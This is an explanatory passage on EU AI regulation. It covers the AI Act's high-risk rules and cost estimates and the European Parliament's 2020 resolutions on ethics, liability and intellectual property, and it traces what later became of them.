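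1. **Products.** An AI system that serves as a safety component is high-risk if existing law already requires an independent body to assess the product.
2. **Listed uses.** For other systems, legislators draw up a list of specific uses. They consider how severe and widespread the harm could be, whether people can opt out, how vulnerable they are, whether the outcome is reversible, and whether existing law already offers protection.

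To prepare the list, the Commission started from 132 uses of AI in a draft technical report by international standards bodies. It also considered letting developers classify their own systems under general criteria. This might have caught dangers that the list missed, but the Commission concluded that it would leave developers too uncertain about their duties.

The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) records two verdicts on the study by the Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments. The Board rejected the first draft after a meeting on 16 December 2020. It found the options lacking in detail and their relation to the planned liability rules unclear, and it could not tell whether the costs would keep small firms out of the market. It also asked why the Commission had selected four practices for prohibition, and how anyone could reliably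 identify high risk in systems that are complex, unpredictable and constantly changing.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board approved a revised impact assessment on 22 March 2021, a month before the Commission proposed the law. The Board still complained that the Commission had not justified its cost figures or given their sources, and asked it to explain where the figures differed from the supporting study.

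The Commission estimated that a company already following good practice would spend at most about €10,000 per application on data, documentation and information for users. Because the company would do about a third of this work anyway, the added cost would be €6,000 to €7,000, or roughly 4% of the €170,000 that the Commission assumed for developing an average system. Independent checks and human oversight would cost extra. If the rules covered all AI, the total in 2025 would be about €3 billion. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) gives a total of €100 million to €500 million, based on the assumption that only 5 to 15% of applications would be high-risk.

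The estimate depends heavily on that 5 to 15%, for which the Commission had little evidence. The Commission acknowledged that it could not be precise before legislators had settled the list, and reasoned that high-risk uses would be exceptional. Voss (2022), a German conservative member of the European Parliament, countered that the sectors concerned made up as much as 35% of the European economy. That figure is no better as an estimate of the share of AI systems, because it counts every activity in those sectors, including the harmless ones. But Voss was right that the true share was unknown. The Commission put no monetary value on the benefits, so its case for Option 3+ rests on its reasoning about likely effects. The cost figures show only that the burden per system seemed bearable.

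### From the White Paper to the AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and Parliament and the Council adopted it in 2024 after changing it considerably.

| Issue | White Paper (2020) | Proposal (2021) | AI Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk test | Sector and use must both be risky, with exceptions | Certain product safety components, plus a list of uses | Same two routes, but a listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk |
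| Bans | None | Harmful manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities, some police biometrics | Eight practices, including most emotion recognition at work and in schools |
| Remote biometric identification | Always high-risk; public debate on its use | Ban on live police use in public places, with exceptions; otherwise high-risk | Similar ban and exceptions, plus limits on police searches of recordings |
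| Low-risk AI | Voluntary label | Voluntary codes of conduct; some transparency duties | Voluntary codes of conduct; some transparency duties |
| General-purpose models | No specific rules | No specific rules | Documentation and copyright duties; more for models with systemic risk |

The exemption for listed systems partly revives an idea that the Commission had rejected in 2021. A developer may use the exemption if it decides that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because the system performs only a narrow procedural task, but it must document its reasons. It cannot use the exemption if the system profiles people.

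Civil society groups got some of what they had asked for. EDRi's *Remote biometric identification*, a guide by a network of digital rights organisations, describes the 2021 proposal as containing an "in-principle ban", though the exceptions covered searches for missing children, terrorist threats and suspects in serious crimes. The Commission had planned a public database of many high-risk systems, similar to the registers Access Now wanted. It had rejected a separate fundamental rights assessment, arguing that data protection law already required a comparable one. Legislators nevertheless added the assessment for public bodies and some private users, including banks that assess creditworthiness.

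The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its first bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. But the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Under the amended timetable, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Companies will have to meet the first high-risk requirements almost eight years after the Commission outlined them in the White Paper.

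## The European Parliament's October 2020 resolutions on ethics, liability and intellectual property

On 20 October 2020, three months after the Commission published its options for an AI law, the European Parliament adopted three resolutions on AI. In the resolutions on ethics and liability, it asked the Commission to propose new laws and attached a complete draft of each. In the third, on intellectual property, it gave its views without making a formal request.

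### What an Article 225 request can achieve

Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU allows Parliament to ask the Commission for a legislative proposal. A majority of all members must support the request, which in October 2020 meant 353 of 705. An ordinary own-initiative resolution, such as the one on intellectual property, needs only a majority of the votes cast. If the Commission decides against a proposal, it must give reasons. Under a 2010 agreement between the two institutions, the Commission must report on its plans within three months. The agreement also requires it to propose a law within a year or put one in its next work programme, unless it explains in detail why it will not.

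The Commission may ignore Parliament's draft and choose another kind of law, and the Council does not have to accept either version. In 2019, von der Leyen made a broader political promise to answer every such request with a legislative act. But she attached conditions, including proportionality and subsidiarity, the principle that the EU acts only where member states cannot achieve the aim well enough on their own. These conditions are loose enough to justify almost any departure from Parliament's text.

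The Commission was already planning to legislate on AI. According to Agence Europe's *Parliament supports a mandatory liability regime for high-risk artificial intelligence systems*, the Commission's new work programme announced legislation on safety, liability, fundamental rights and data, although the programme's annexes did not list it. Parliament was therefore more likely to influence the content of the laws than the decision to propose them.

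### The ethics resolution

Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish Social Democrat, was the rapporteur on ethics, responsible for drafting the text and guiding it through Parliament. "The citizen is at the centre of this proposal," he said, quoted in WiredGov's *AI rules*. Members adopted the *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020) by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions.

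In the draft regulation that the European Parliament (2020) attached, all AI, robotics and related technologies would have to respect human dignity, autonomy, safety and fundamental rights. The detailed duties would apply only to high-risk technologies:

- People must be able to oversee the technology at any time and regain full control, if necessary by stopping it.
- It must be secure, reliable, accurate and easy to explain, with a fall-back plan. If it cannot avoid occasional errors, it must indicate how likely they are. If it fails to meet the safety requirements, people must be able to disable the functions concerned and return to an earlier, safe state.
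- It must not discriminate on a long list of grounds, including political views, education and criminal record. Different treatment is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim and no less harmful alternative exists.
- It must not interfere in elections, contribute to disinformation or widen the gender gap, and must respect workers' rights and promote education and digital literacy.
- Authorities must assess its environmental effects, including energy use and waste, and ensure that somebody reduces them.

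Several of these duties would be hard to apply. It is unclear, for example, how software that controls a power station should promote digital literacy. Parliament also made users, along with developers and deployers, responsible for demonstrating compliance, and defined a user as anyone who uses the technology without developing or deploying it. It explained in the recitals that responsibility would depend on a person's involvement, but a passenger in a driverless taxi would still count as a user.

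The Legal Affairs Committee's version, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), contains an "exhaustive and cumulative" list of what counts as high-risk:

- **Eight sectors:** employment; education; health care; transport; energy; parts of the public sector, such as asylum, border control, the courts and social security; defence and security; and finance, banking and insurance.
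- **Fourteen uses:** recruitment; grading and assessing students; allocating public funds; granting loans; trading, brokering and taxation; medical treatment; elections and political campaigns; public decisions that significantly affect people's rights; self-driving vehicles; control of road traffic; military systems that act autonomously; producing and supplying energy; handling waste; and limiting emissions.

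The word "cumulative" suggests that a technology must match both lists, much like the White Paper's two-criteria test. If so, a political party's campaign software could fall outside the rules, because campaigning is a listed use but belongs to none of the listed sectors. The list is also not quite exhaustive, since the entry on trading and taxation ends with "etc." The inclusion of both finance and loans does settle the White Paper's unclear treatment of credit.

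Each member state would appoint an independent public authority to decide whether a technology was high-risk, check that it complied and monitor it afterwards. The Commission would maintain a common list of high-risk technologies, so that a system would be classified the same way in every member state. The White Paper had left pre-sale checks to independent testing bodies and existing sector procedures.

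A high-risk technology that passed would receive a European certificate of ethical compliance. Companies with lower-risk products could apply for one too, but only after the authority had checked the product. The certificate would therefore offer more assurance than the Commission's voluntary label, but it would take more of the authorities' resources. The committee suggested that public bodies could require it when buying high-risk technology, and that schools should aim to use certified systems.

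The committee's draft would have let only public authorities use biometric recognition to identify people remotely in public places, and only for reasons of substantial public interest. They would have had to tell the public and limit the use to specific aims, places and periods. According to a recital, authorities could act to protect people or deal with national emergencies, but not to protect property. The police could perhaps search a station for an abducted child, but a shopping centre could not use the technology against shoplifters. The draft went well beyond the White Paper but was weaker than the moratorium the EDPS wanted, because the police could start using the technology at once.

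Parliament also went further than the White Paper on the environment, gender equality and defence. It regretted that the Commission had left out military AI, and it put autonomous weapons and other military systems on the high-risk list. Including them was legally awkward because the draft rested on the EU's internal market powers, while defence remains mainly a national responsibility. The AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

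The Commission answered the ethics request with its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act. In the proposal's explanatory part, it wrote that it had taken the resolution into account "in full respect of proportionality, subsidiarity and better law making principles". The proposal kept the White Paper's mandatory requirements for high-risk AI but left out the certificate and the duty to assess environmental effects, and it let most developers of listed high-risk systems assess their own compliance. The fundamental rights assessment legislators later added for public bodies resembles one suggested in a recital of the committee's draft. The final Act's ban on live biometric identification covers only the police, so the shopping centre's system falls under data protection law and the high-risk rules.

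### The liability resolution

Parliament adopted the *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), for which Axel Voss was rapporteur, by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. It wanted to keep the Product Liability Directive for claims against producers, with updates for digital products, and to add a regulation for claims against operators. It compared an operator to the owner of a car, who controls a risk to other people. A pedestrian injured by a delivery robot, for example, has no contract with the company running it and would struggle to prove that the company had been careless.

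The draft distinguishes two kinds of operator. A **frontend operator** benefits from the system's operation and has some control over its risk, like a courier company that sends out delivery robots. A **backend operator** continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and essential support, like a software company that keeps updating the robots' maps. The victim could claim the full compensation from either. Whoever paid could recover part of the money from the other, according to how much control each had over the risk. If the backend operator was also the producer, the Product Liability Directive would apply to it instead.

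Operators of high-risk systems would face **strict liability**. They could avoid liability only by proving force majeure, an extraordinary event beyond their control, and not by showing that they had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. The victim would still have to show that the system had caused the harm. The frontend operator would have to insure the system's operation, and the backend operator its own services.

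Parliament's definition of "high risk" here was narrower than in the ethics resolution. To qualify, a system had to operate autonomously and be able to cause significant harm "in a manner that is random". Parliament contrasted people in a public square, whom nobody can identify in advance, with a patient who has agreed to surgery. A surgical robot might therefore fall outside the strict rules even though a malfunction could kill the patient.

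The proposed regulation would list all high-risk systems in an annex, which the Commission would review at least every six months. Parliament left the annex blank. It also wanted strict liability to cover unlisted systems that repeatedly caused serious harm. If such a system was later listed, the listing would apply retroactively from the first proven serious incident. Retroactive listing would help early victims, but it could make an operator strictly liable for accidents it had not known it needed to insure against.

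For all other AI, Parliament chose fault-based liability but placed the burden of proof on the operator. The operator could avoid liability by proving that someone had activated the system without the operator's knowledge, despite reasonable precautions. Otherwise, the operator had to prove that it had chosen a suitable system, started it properly, monitored it and installed all updates. If a hacker caused the damage and could not be found or could not pay, the operator would have to compensate the victim.

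#### How the caps would work

Under strict liability, an operator would pay at most €2 million for death or injury, and at most €1 million for damage to property or for significant immaterial harm that led to a verifiable economic loss. A contract lost because of a system's error might qualify as such a loss, but humiliation or a loss of privacy alone would not. If the same operation of a system harmed several people, the limits would apply to their combined claims, and each payment would be reduced in proportion if the total exceeded the limit.

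Suppose a high-risk delivery robot injures eight people in one incident, and each proves €400,000 in medical costs and lost earnings. Their claims total €3.2 million, but the operator owes only €2 million, so each victim receives €250,000, which is €150,000 less than they lost. If the robot had injured only one of them, that person would have received the full €400,000.

The victims could seek the rest from the manufacturer if the robot was defective. Parliament also encouraged member states to set up special funds for cases where damage greatly exceeded the caps, but it rejected a publicly funded EU-level compensation scheme. The draft does not mention ordinary negligence claims among the additional claims it preserves.

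The caps could also leave victims of high-risk AI with less compensation than victims of other AI, for which national law would set the amount. The same eight people might recover all €3.2 million from the operator of a robot that was not high-risk. Their claim would be less certain, however, because that operator could avoid liability by proving it had taken care, a defence unavailable to the operator of a high-risk robot.

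#### Arguments for and against strict liability

Parliament's main argument was fairness to victims, who did not choose the risk and cannot examine the system. The operator decides where and when to use the system and earns money from it. Strict liability also removes the dispute over whether the operator was careful, which makes claims cheaper and more predictable. It gives operators a financial reason to choose safer systems and keep them away from crowds.

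However, an operator may know little about the algorithm. A café that hires a cleaning robot can decide when to run it, but cannot repair its navigation software. Parliament answered that the café could recover the money from the producer after compensating the victim. But the café would have to prove a defect, so it would face the difficulty of examining the software instead of the victim. That may still be an improvement for a large company with many robots and a good insurer, but this is less clear for a small business.

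Insurance was the other difficulty. Parliament acknowledged that insurers had little data on AI accidents, and feared that leaving compulsory insurance entirely to the market would make premiums disproportionately high. The caps on compensation would make an insurer's maximum loss easier to calculate, but victims of large accidents would receive less. Parliament also described highly autonomous systems as "still very rare", which weakened the case for acting immediately. Strict liability is easiest to justify for machines that move among strangers, where cars offer a long-established model. It is harder to justify for software that causes mainly financial loss, because a market forecast can be wrong without anyone having created an unusual danger.

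### What became of the liability proposals

In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that took a different approach. Victims would still have to prove fault in most cases, but courts could order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a company refused, the court could presume that it had breached its duty of care. Courts could also presume that a proven fault had led to the AI system's harmful output, if this was reasonably likely and the victim had shown that the output caused the damage. The Commission left strict liability and compulsory insurance to a review five years after the rules took effect in national law.

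In the example, the eight victims would first have to show that the robot's operator had broken a duty, perhaps by ignoring the instructions for use. Parliament's draft would remove that requirement.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board had already noticed the difference in its opinion on the draft study (European Commission, *Impact assessment / Liability rules for Artificial Intelligence*, 2022), where it asked why the Commission had not considered Parliament's "complete reversal of the burden of proof". That phrase overstates Parliament's request for ordinary AI, which was to reverse the burden only for fault. It also does not describe strict liability, where fault is irrelevant.

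The Commission's draft study estimated that easier proof would save victims about €2,000 per case and cost businesses €200 to €1,600 per case. It also estimated that liability insurance premiums across the EU would rise by €5.35 million to €16.1 million a year, and that the value of the AI market would rise by roughly €500 million to €1.1 billion. The market estimate assumed 5% growth in the part of the market affected by legal uncertainty. The Commission took the 5% figure from the lower end of a supporting study. That study combined easier proof with strict liability for some applications, but the Commission's preferred option left strict liability out. The Board found the conclusion that benefits would exceed costs insufficiently supported. The figures are therefore poor evidence that the Commission's method was better than Parliament's.

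In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October. Voss, by then the directive's rapporteur, opposed the decision.

The EU did act on the other part of Parliament's plan. In 2024 it adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, and treats their developers as manufacturers, as Parliament had asked. A manufacturer can be liable for defects that arise after the sale if it still controls the product, for example through updates. Courts can order manufacturers to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

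| Rules | Who pays | What the victim must prove | Limit on compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament's draft, high-risk AI | Operator | Harm, and that the system caused it | €2 million or €1 million, depending on the harm |
| Parliament's draft, other AI | Operator, unless it disproves fault | Harm, and that the system caused it | Set by national law |
| Commission's 2022 proposal, withdrawn | Whoever was at fault | Harm, fault, and that the AI output caused the harm | Set by national law |
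| New Product Liability Directive | Manufacturer | Harm, a defect and a causal link, with presumptions in difficult cases | None |

If a faulty update prevents the delivery robot from braking, the manufacturer may now have to compensate all eight people in full. If the robot works properly but the courier company carelessly sends it into a crowd, the victims' compensation depends on national law, which varies between countries. The new directive also provides no compensation for discrimination or loss of privacy alone. Parliament's draft would have covered such harm only where it caused a verifiable economic loss.

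### Intellectual property and the later dispute over training data

Stéphane Séjourné, a French liberal, was the rapporteur on intellectual property, according to the European Parliament's summary of the committee stage, *Intellectual property rights for the development of artificial intelligence technologies* (2020). Parliament adopted the resolution by 612 votes to 66, with 12 abstentions. Its summary of the adopted text, which has the same title (2020), records Parliament's complaint that the Commission had not addressed the protection of intellectual property in AI development.

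Parliament refused to give AI **legal personality**, the capacity to hold rights and duties as a company does. In 2017 it had asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. In 2020 it argued that allowing AI to own creative works would reduce the incentives for human creators. It also rejected legal personality in the liability resolution, reasoning that harm from AI nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with a system.

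The resolution distinguishes AI-assisted from AI-generated works. If a photographer uses AI to sharpen a picture she composed, existing copyright law still applies. A picture that a system produces autonomously might not qualify for copyright, because EU law protects the author's own intellectual creation and Parliament linked originality to a natural person. Parliament said that if legislators protected such works, only people or companies should own the rights. It did not specify how much human input turns a generated work into an assisted one, which matters when someone writes a detailed prompt and selects one image from hundreds.

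Parliament took a more favourable view of technical creations generated by AI than of art. It wanted intellectual property law to protect such creations and so encourage investment. The difference follows from the purpose of each right, since copyright protects an author's personal expression while a patent rewards a technical solution. Mathematical methods cannot be patented as such, but an invention that uses them for a technical purpose can. Parliament also insisted that AI could not replace case-by-case human review in granting rights or judging infringements. The International Trademark Association, which represents trademark owners, welcomed provisions on registration and enforcement that it had sought (INTA, *IP Rights and AI*, 2020).

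On training data, Parliament referred to the exceptions in the EU's 2019 copyright directive. One allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the rights holder has reserved that use. Another covers scientific research by research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, and rights holders cannot opt out of it. Parliament did not ask for payment to authors whose works developers used in training.

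Generative AI made this a much larger dispute. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect reservations by rights holders. They must also publish a summary of their training content. These duties give authors some information, but the summary may not show whether a developer used a particular novel.

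In March 2026 Parliament adopted a new resolution on copyright and generative AI, again with Voss as rapporteur. Parliament asked for itemised information about the protected works used in training and for fair payment to rights holders. It also wanted EU copyright law to apply to every generative model on the EU market, wherever the developer trained it. It said that works generated entirely by AI should remain outside copyright, whereas in 2020 it had said only that they "might not be eligible". Like the 2020 text on intellectual property, this was an ordinary own-initiative resolution, so Article 225 does not require the Commission to give reasons if it proposes no law.
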